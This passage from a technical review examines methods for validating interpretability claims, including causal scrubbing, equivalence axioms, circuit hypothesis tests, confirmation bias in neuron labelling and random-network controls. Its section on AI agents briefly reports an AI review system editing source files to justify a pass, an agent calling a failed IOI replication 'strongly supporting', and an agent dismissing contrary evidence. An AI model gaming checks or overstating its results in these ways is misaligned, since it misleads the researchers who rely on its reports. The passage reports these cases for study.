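It is unclear how good these scores are. A score of 72% could mean that the hypothesis lacks a few details or that it is seriously wrong. One of the method's authors later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew what the percentages meant. In another comment, co-author Buck Shlegeris said the negative results persuaded Redwood to stop its interpretability research. He thinks few people built on the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

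Barez and colleagues still list causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate causal claims, alongside interchange interventions. But causal scrubbing is a hard test to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that even a test that resampled only the supposedly irrelevant parts was much harder to pass than the mean ablation ultimately used.

The method can also be very slow. If A and B both read from an earlier component, scrubbing has to run that component separately for each, because each needs its own input. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of paths through the hypothesis. If a hypothesis names one head in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and connects every head to all later ones, there are 2¹², or 4,096, paths from input to output. With two heads per layer, there are 3¹², or 531,441.

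### How a false hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing compares average performance, so errors can cancel. Suppose a network decides whether a number in a sentence is greater than 50, and it is wrong only when the sentence begins with "The", which 10% of the sentences do. A hypothesis that ignores the first word misses the cause of every error. Scrubbing resamples that word, which corrects most of the old errors but creates just as many new ones. Accuracy stays at 90% and the hypothesis recovers 100% of performance, although 18% of the answers have changed. Comparing the answers on each input before and after scrubbing would expose the problem.

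Chan and colleagues describe two related cases. In the first, some components suppress a useful heuristic, as the Negative Name Movers do in the IOI circuit. Leaving them out of a hypothesis can improve performance enough to hide other omissions. In the second, resampling can remove harmful noise. If two components share the same random error of +1 or −1, their sum has an error variance of 4, but giving them separate inputs makes the errors independent and reduces the variance to 2.

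A hypothesis can also pass because it is too coarse. For the network that adds a, b and c, a hypothesis with one node for the total permits only swaps between inputs with the same total, so it passes whether the network computes a + b first or b + c first. A hypothesis with a separate node for a + b is easier to refute. If the location really holds b + c, replacing its activation on (1,2,3) with the one from (2,1,5) changes the output from 6 to 7, even though a + b is 3 in both. At the other extreme, a hypothesis that every component forwards everything it receives permits no swaps that change anything, so it always gets a perfect score.

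Scrubbing also cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data, such as "the repeated name" and "the subject of the last clause" in the original IOI sentences. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way harms performance most. This would help with omissions and coarse hypotheses, but the adversary would still need data in which the two properties differ.

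### How strict it is compared with causal abstraction

Neither causal scrubbing nor a test based on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is always stricter than the other. Scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour, so, unlike an interchange intervention, it never directly tests a predicted change in the output.

Scrubbing is stricter about what a hypothesis leaves out. Suppose the adding network stores a + b where we expect, but c reaches the output through a head that isn't in the hypothesis. Swapping a + b gives the predicted totals because the head still runs on the base input, so IIA is 100%. Scrubbing resamples the head, so the totals come out wrong.

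Both methods usually judge a hypothesis by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that this does not directly check the intermediate steps.

### Four axioms for an interpretation

Palumbo and colleagues borrow from abstract interpretation, a way of analysing computer programs by approximating what they do. They divide the network and the interpretation into the same number of sequential steps. A function αᵢ translates the network's activations after step i into the interpretation's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations.

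Let M(x) be the network's answer to input x, Mᵢ(x) its activations after step i, and Rᵢ the part of the network after that step. Let hᵢ be step i of the interpretation and Hᵢ its first i steps together. For every step, each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on a random input.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The interpretation, run from the start, reaches the same state as the network | αᵢ(Mᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(α₀(x)) |
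| Component equivalence | From the network's previous state, one step of the interpretation gives the network's next state | αᵢ(Mᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Mᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first i steps with the interpretation's doesn't change the answer | M(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(α₀(x)))) |
| Component replaceability | Replacing only step i doesn't change the answer | M(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Mᵢ₋₁(x))))) |

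If a network adds (1,2,3) from left to right, equivalence after the first step requires α₁ to read a 3 from the activations. Replaceability requires the network to still output 6 when we encode a 3 with γ₁ and run the rest of the network.

The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 50%. To estimate ε, Palumbo and colleagues count failures on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The estimate is therefore slightly above zero even if no test input fails.

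### A transformer that solves satisfiability problems

Their first case study is a two-layer transformer for 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", and the network has to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes the whole formula true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of test examples correctly.

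Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first layer parses the formula into clauses. There are 32 possible choices of values for the variables, and 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula under different choices. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists the choices that activate each neuron. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that a choice makes a neuron less active.

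| Part of the interpretation | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing into clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, as decision trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, as simple lists | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Final answer, after decision trees | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Final answer, after simple lists | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

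The two rows for the neurons are the best argument for checking intermediate steps. The simple lists are much worse at predicting which neurons are active, but they preserve the network's answer better. One active neuron is enough for "satisfiable", so many errors about the others do not change the answer. A test based only on outputs would therefore favour the less accurate description.

The translation functions also affect the results. The parsing step has almost no errors if the order of the two terms in a clause is ignored, but an error rate of 84.9% if it isn't. Ignoring the order is easy to defend, because "x₀ or x₁" means the same as "x₁ or x₀" and the second layer hardly distinguishes them. The choice of γ for the neurons is more questionable, because Palumbo and colleagues had to give active neurons an artificially high value of 2. Without it, the replaceability errors rose to 24.9%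 for the decision trees and 13.5% for the lists. The low errors in the table are therefore weaker evidence about how the network works at its normal activations.

The second case study is a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analysed in 2023. It adds two numbers modulo 113. In their interpretation, the network represents the inputs a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies, uses trigonometric identities to combine these into the sines and cosines of a + b, and chooses the answer c for which the sum of the cosines of a + b − c at these frequencies is largest.

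These intermediate values are continuous, so requiring an exact match would be too strict. For the first step, Palumbo and colleagues rounded to three decimal places. For the second, they counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the network and on the rest of the interpretation. The error rate was then 0.03%, which corresponds to no mismatches. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the step failed both equivalence axioms on every input. The perfect result for this step therefore shows that the differences don't affect the answer, but not that the interpretation predicts the internal values. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

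The axioms don't specify how small ε must be. Palumbo and colleagues say that both interpretations satisfy them, although one description of the 2-SAT neurons is wrong somewhere on up to 30.9% of formulas. The separate error rates are more informative than the statement that the axioms are satisfied.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test which components and connections belong to a circuit, not what they compute, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test has a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers reject only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Here C is the circuit, M the model, M∖C the model without the circuit's edges, and R a random circuit. The score s measures performance on one input, and D is the average gap between a circuit's scores and the full model's.

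| Test | Null hypothesis | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the model on about half of inputs | 0.4 < P(s(C) > s(M)) < 0.6 |
| Independence | Scores without the circuit are unrelated to the full model's scores | s(M∖C) ⊥ s(M) |
| Minimality | Removing edge e changes the score more than removing most irrelevant edges e′ | P(δ(e) > δ(e′)) > 0.9 |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is closer to the model than fewer than 90% of random circuits | P(D(C) < D(R)) < 0.9 |
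| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | P(D(M∖C) > D(M∖R)) ≤ 0.9 |

The first three tests are idealised. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is perfect, so a circuit passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis. The last two tests are more flexible, and a circuit passes them only if the data contradict the null hypothesis that it is unremarkable.

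For minimality, δ is the average change in score when researchers remove an edge. Nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant, so Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the edges that path added, and measure the change in score. Repeating this at least 1,000 times shows how large a change to expect from an irrelevant edge. For the two flexible tests, they build 100 random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reaches a chosen size.

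The tests covered two circuits compiled with Tracr and four from earlier interpretability research. The Docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation. The last two columns give the results for partial necessity, with random circuits taken either from edges outside the tested circuit or from the whole model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Necessity, edges outside | Necessity, whole model |
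|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, share of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tracr, reversing a list | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Fail |

The Docstring result for minimality is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text reports a pass, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges mattered more than irrelevant ones.

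None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit scored higher than GPT-2 small on 24% of inputs, and the others scored higher than their models on 3% to 10%. The test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores slightly lower on every input therefore fails, while one that scores far higher on half the inputs and far lower on the rest passes. The test also doesn't work for ties, so Shi and colleagues counted the Tracr circuits, whose scores match their models' by design, as passing.

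The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is not strong evidence. Its measured dependence was 0.001 to three decimal places, the same as for the IOI and Docstring circuits, which failed. The induction dataset had only 40 sequences, which may be too few to detect a relationship. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real relationship.

The IOI circuit fails Shi and colleagues' minimality test, although Wang and colleagues found that every component passed theirs. The results may differ because Shi and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, leave possible duplicates in place, so an edge that serves as a backup can look unnecessary. Removing many edges at once gives clearer evidence that a circuit contains unnecessary ones. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

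### Random circuits as a reference

Comparing a circuit with random circuits makes its raw faithfulness score easier to interpret. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Docstring circuits did better than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

Still, the standard is low, because a random circuit can easily lack an edge that the task needs. Shi and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a random circuit contains the whole proposed circuit. If the proposed circuit is what performs the task, the share of random circuits that match its faithfulness should be about the same as the share that contain it. The induction circuit fitted this pattern better than the Docstring circuit.

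The partial necessity results also depend on the type of ablation. When Shi and colleagues resampled activations from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing findings with those from randomised networks, and calls these tests the closest existing version of that proposal. But a random circuit inside a trained model is a different control from a network with random weights.

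Comparing a circuit with random ones also doesn't account for how researchers found it. If they search thousands of candidates and keep the best, it will probably beat random circuits. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by repeating the whole selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. The real result then has to stand out from what the search finds by chance.

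Researchers can also mislead themselves by watching the results and stopping when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence intervals that remain valid however often researchers check them. The intervals also stay valid when researchers test suspected failures more often, as long as those tests get correspondingly less weight in the average. Even with a sample size fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 4,600 interventions to estimate an average score to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. In experiments on image classifiers and IOI circuits, Asiaee found that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

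### What a pass or a failure establishes

| Test | A pass establishes | A failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Average performance survives the swaps that the hypothesis permits on this dataset | At least one permitted swap matters, so the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete |
| Equivalence axioms | The interpretation predicts the network's internal states, as translated by α | The proposed steps or the translation are wrong |
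| Replaceability axioms | The network gives the same answers when it continues from the interpretation's states | The proposed steps or γ lose something the network needs |
| Equivalence test | The data don't show that circuit or model wins more often | One of them clearly wins more often |
| Independence test | The data don't show any task information outside the circuit | The rest of the model still carries task information |
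| Minimality test | The data don't show that any edge is unnecessary | At least one edge matters no more than most irrelevant ones, though it may be a backup |
| Sufficiency test | The circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a given size | The data don't show that the circuit is better than chance |
| Partial necessity test | Removing the circuit usually does more damage than removing a random one | The data don't show that these edges matter especially |

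More data makes the independence test harder to pass, because a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial relationship between the rest of the model and the full model. It also makes the sufficiency test easier to pass for any circuit that is truly better than 90% of random ones. A published pass or failure therefore means little without the sample size and effect size.

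## Confirmation bias in labelling and circuit analysis

A statistical test can correct for a search through thousands of circuits, but not for how researchers chose the behaviour, the prompts and the wording of the claim. Confirmation bias can influence each of these choices. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) defines this bias as a tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief instead of evidence that challenges it.

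The classic demonstration of confirmation bias is a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, which was "any three numbers in increasing order". They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" without finding out that the guess is too narrow. Six people were right the first time they announced a rule. On average, they had proposed 1.79 triples that did not fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for the others.

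Testing cases that fit a guess can show that the guess is wrong, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. Suppose a researcher labels a neuron "years". If it responds only to years before 2000, trying "2003" will expose the error. If it responds to all numbers, the researcher has to try something that isn't a year, such as a price.

### Where the bias can enter

Researchers' expectations can affect the result of a circuit study at several stages. Researchers choose a behaviour and prompts for which a neat algorithm seems likely, and they illustrate their findings with the clearest attention patterns. Once they have named a head a "Name Mover", they may interpret later results to fit that name. They may also stop searching once one explanation fits, then test it with the same prompts and interventions that suggested it.

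Researchers have measured many of the errors that confirmation bias could cause, such as labels that fail on new text, but there is much less evidence about what causes them. The idea that researchers' expectations cause these errors comes mainly from psychology and the history of neuroscience, and an unbiased researcher with too narrow a dataset could make the same mistakes.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) develop the comparison with neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Early researchers found brain cells that respond to faces and proposed that the brain represents objects with such cells. Later researchers focused on patterns across many cells. Hu and colleagues see a similar history in research on image networks, and recommend treating the choice of unit (a neuron, a feature or a circuit) as a hypothesis. This advice is sensible, but the analogy doesn't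 show how often interpretability researchers choose the wrong unit.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued early on that the field relied too much on intuition. They warned that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network even if the picture is misleading, and that inspecting examples by eye can "serve as a Rorschach test for a researcher". One of their examples is a neuron that seemed to track sentiment in text. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that ablating it had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment, although other neurons may have compensated.

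Their main recommendation is to state hypotheses that an experiment could contradict. They show how to improve a vague hypothesis about selective neurons, which respond mostly to one feature, such as curves.

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons | They might exist without mattering |
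| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | Makes a causal prediction but names no rival |
| Strong | Ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions across many neurons, ablating such a direction should do more damage | Names two rivals and a result that would favour each |

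### Labels from the strongest examples

Researchers usually label a neuron or SAE feature by running a large collection of text through the network, taking the passages that activate that neuron or feature most strongly, and describing what they have in common. This procedure ignores weaker activations and encourages researchers to find a theme whether or not there is one.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) shows that the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead researchers about what it encodes. A neuron in BERT can seem to encode one simple concept when its top sentences come from one dataset and a different concept when they come from another, although it actually encodes something far more complex than either.

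The same illusion occurs with linear combinations of activations, so looking at directions instead of single neurons does not avoid it. A theme shared by the top-activating sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron or direction represents that theme in general.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the sentences people could write. Sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together in that space, so the most extreme ones in any direction are likely to resemble each other. New sentences from the same dataset would therefore support the wrong label, so researchers need a different dataset to expose the error.

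### How an automated score checks a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this process for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

1. The researchers run the network on 50,000 text passages and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. GPT-4 reads these passages with their activations and writes a short label.
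3. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, sees only the label and new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Most neurons rarely activate, so a random sample of text may contain almost no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of top passages and random ones. In a causal test, they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured the change in the network's output, but this test took too much compute to use widely.

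Most labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. The OpenAI researchers warned that even these labels might describe only a correlation and fail on unfamiliar text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of them. The neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fit their labels (precision), and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons fit the labels (recall). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded in a sentence about a Wednesday but not in one about a Thursday. They also swapped activations between prompts and found no evidence that the neurons were causally responsible for the concepts in their labels.

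They give an example of a wrong label getting a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is scored on five top-activating passages and five random ones. The top-activating passages all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Testing the neuron on "2001" directly would expose the error.

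A label can also be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that develops such scores, notes that a simulator could get a high correlation by predicting activation for the word "stop" in every context, even if the neuron responds to it in only some contexts.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well a simple rule performs without seeing any label. Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, a website that stores labels and scores for SAE features. One of its scores, fuzzing, comes from showing a language model short passages with some tokens marked and asking whether the marked tokens fit the label.

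The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activate the feature and 3.6 in passages that don't. Within one test, every non-activating passage had the same number of marks. A rule that answers "no" to passages with that number and "yes" to the rest was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two types of passage. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

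This rule requires the number in advance. Another rule, which calculates a cut-off from the marks alone, scored 90.2% on 500 new GPT-2 features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Chen had fixed the rule and the analysis before running this test. The result on a small sample from Gemma was inconclusive.

The language models did not seem to be counting marks, and the labels do contain information. On ordinary passages without these clues, one model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right labels and at 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. Chen doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong, but a fuzzing score of 84% is weak evidence for a label if a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher. Other researchers have found that SAEs trained on random networks score almost as well as those trained on real ones.

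### When AI agents do the interpreting

Language models can now choose the experiments as well as write the labels. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.1 analyses a given list of circuit components one by one. In each round it proposes three to five hypotheses about a component, then chooses experiments such as activation patching to run. The researchers tested the system on six published circuit analyses, including IOI, and had GPT-5 match its explanations to the published ones.

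The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that read one fixed set of results and could not run experiments. Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this kind of comparison:

- **The answer may be in the training data.** When they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads and their functions. During the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, usually avoided the paper's terms and still made mistakes, so the recall was easy to miss.
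- **The answer may be easy to guess.** Claude could also propose an algorithm close to the published one for retrieving the contents of boxes, although it showed no sign of knowing that paper.
- **The published answer may be wrong or incomplete.** An earlier study had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head. In 150 passages of general text, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time.
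- **Comparing conclusions ignores how the agent reached them.** An agent that tests its idea on new prompts gets no more credit than one that guesses.

To separate recall from reasoning on IOI, they mixed the experimental results with scrambled copies. Accuracy fell substantially when the scrambled share exceeded 70%, which would not happen if the agent relied on memory alone. Accuracy barely fell when the share was lower, either because Claude remembered the answer or because enough of the real signal remained.

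They also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so heads that an agent groups together should be interchangeable. On IOI in GPT-2 small, groupings that did better on this check also agreed more with the published classes, but in Pythia-160M the two measures were almost unrelated. The check also can't detect when a group of similar heads all have the same wrong label.

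In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small transformers whose components have known roles. They avoided published circuits, including IOI, which agents might remember. The agent proposes a role for each component, tests it with an intervention and tries again if the test refutes it. The best of four models chose the right category of role for 79% of components. Descriptions of what the components do were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fit their observations, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests, code that didn't run or unresolved hypotheses.

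Some language models show confirmation bias. Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, a version of Wason's task and found that they often tested only triples that fit their current guess. Prompts that encouraged the models to consider counterexamples raised the success rate from 42% to 56% among the six that reason before answering. The effect on the other five was mixed, and one of the two prompts lowered their average success rate from 19% to 13%.

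An example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) shows what confirmation bias can look like in research. An agent generated its own data and concluded that no model exceeded 85% accuracy on it. The agent noted that this data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the possibility with irrelevant arguments, even though a model had reached 100% on an earlier, easier version of the data. This is a single case from outside interpretability, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

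### Checking the code instead of the story

Good writing can also make it harder to notice that a report's results contradict its conclusion. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that inspects a project's code and data, reruns the experiments and tests whether the findings extend to new models or inputs. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects: ten replications and ten open-ended studies by AI agents, and ten code repositories from human researchers.

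Human reviewers found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these and 51 that the reviewers had missed. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of checks. Versions of the system that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with the reviewers on about 45%.

In an attempt to replicate the IOI circuit, an agent wrote that the result "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, removing the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. A third project reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it came from only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72, so this error made the result look worse, and not every undisclosed choice reflects a wish for a better score.

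More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but these failures include routine problems such as missing packages. The count of 51 extra failures is also uncertain because only one person reviewed each project, all three reviewers were among the paper's authors, and some disagreements came from different readings of the checklist. In early runs, the system edited source files to justify a pass. Agreement dropped sharply without execution, which is better evidence that a written account is not enough. Rerunning code can show that a conclusion follows from an experiment, but not that the experiment was able to distinguish the interpretation from its rivals.

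### Which remedies researchers have tried

Researchers can limit their freedom to fit an interpretation to the results by stating predictions before they see the data, a practice called preregistration. A few interpretability studies have done this. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which examines why language models make sign errors in mathematics, fixed six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each before its authors looked at the held-out data. It tested each prediction once and reports the failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a separate category for predictions that an experiment turned out not to test, so that they don't count as successes.

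The value of recording predictions in advance is clearest when some of them fail. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of combining the weights of several networks, recorded fourteen predictions in advance. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. Without that record, the paper could have presented the seven successes as its only predictions.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues, contrary to some critics, that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can try many versions and report only the one that works. They could also do this before registering, so the paper asks them to disclose their pilot tests. Readers are unlikely to detect selective reporting afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations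 of how an input would have to change to alter a model's decision. Quality scores often varied more between random seeds than between honest and selective reports.

Held-out data is more common than preregistration, but as the BERT study shows, it has to differ from the original data in ways that could expose a wrong label. Deliberately searching for counterexamples can help. OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then revising the label using the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues' audit is stricter because it checks for both types of error.

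Rival hypotheses are useful only if they predict different results. Hu and colleagues give an example from research on mice that have to remember a planned movement. Activity in one side of the brain might sustain itself, both sides might hold separate copies, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered, but it did not recover in time when they silenced both. This suggested that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Wang and colleagues use the same logic to test whether attention heads pass on a name or a position. An agent that lists three to five hypotheses per round also needs an experiment that can distinguish them.

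Blinding, in which judges don't know which condition they are looking at, is easy to apply to labels because the judges only rate text. Khan and colleagues, for example, hid which model had written each explanation from the two people who rated a sample. Someone interpreting a patching experiment usually knows which head they patched and what they expect it to do, but a colleague could hide the heads' names and mix in irrelevant heads.

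Independent replication can catch errors that the original team has a motive to overlook. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, and propose a public platform for critiques, negative results and replications. A second team that reuses the original prompts and ablation method may repeat the first team's mistakes, and Mahale's results show how much a circuit can change when analysts make different choices. AI agents could make replication much less work, but an agent isn't an independent check if the published result was in its training data or prompt.

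## Random networks and random features as controls

If a method finds an explanation in almost any network, replication won't reveal the problem, because a second team that repeats the analysis will find an explanation too. To detect it, researchers run the whole analysis on a null model, a comparison system that lacks the claimed mechanism. If the analysis produces an equally convincing explanation of the null model, the original result is poor evidence for the mechanism.

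The best-known example comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels (small volumes), so if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, we should expect about 130 false positives. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize and, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, changed how researchers think about such corrections.

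In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so a plausible map is not evidence of what a classifier has learned.

### Testing a result against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this control into a statistical test. Researchers make B random versions of a network, run the same analysis on each, and compute

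p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random versions match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 versions, the lowest possible p is 1/21, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. That threshold still lets through up to 5% of random networks, although the paper states that "no dead salmon artifacts can remain" with fully random weights.

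The paper applies the test to linear probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information. Much of what a probe needs is already in each word's starting vector, or embedding, and survives a pass through random layers, so probes on random networks can also do well.

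A third experiment shows how much the embeddings alone can contribute. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Keeping the embeddings but randomising all the layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers improved on the embeddings only slightly, though by the end they were clearly better than the random ones. The model learns something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

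### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on three random versions of each model. One version used the model's initial weights. The other two replaced each trained weight matrix with random weights of the same mean and variance, except that one of them kept the trained embeddings.

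They also needed a case that should score badly, so they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Two occurrences of "papers", for example, had unrelated vectors.

A language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. These two versions were also generally closer to each other than either was to the noise version on measures of how well the SAE rebuilds the activations.

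The features differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features that responded to many tokens still had labels that scored well. In random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. For example, in one random version of the largest model, a feature's label mentions proper nouns, places, religion and technology, but in all three of its top passages the feature responds to the single token "Christian". The average label score does not show this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to label.

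### Structure that comes from the input

One defence of SAEs is that the features they find in a random network may be real. Suppose each input x is a combination of a few active features, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and the columns of D are the features' directions. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE could correctly find them.

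The noise version supports this defence. The label scores collapsed when the same word no longer had a consistent vector, so they must depend on structure in the text. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that the nonlinear steps in real layers may also add structure. SAEs could compress a small random network's output almost as well when its input was pure noise as when its input was truly sparse data. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the results in transformers.

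In either case, the defence only shows that SAE features can describe the input accurately. A researcher who wants to explain what the network has learned to compute needs features that a random network would not provide. Two earlier studies did find differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their label scores, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

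### Random features in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether an SAE has to learn its features to score well. They began with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of the 3,200 features. They measured explained variance, which is 0 if the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly.

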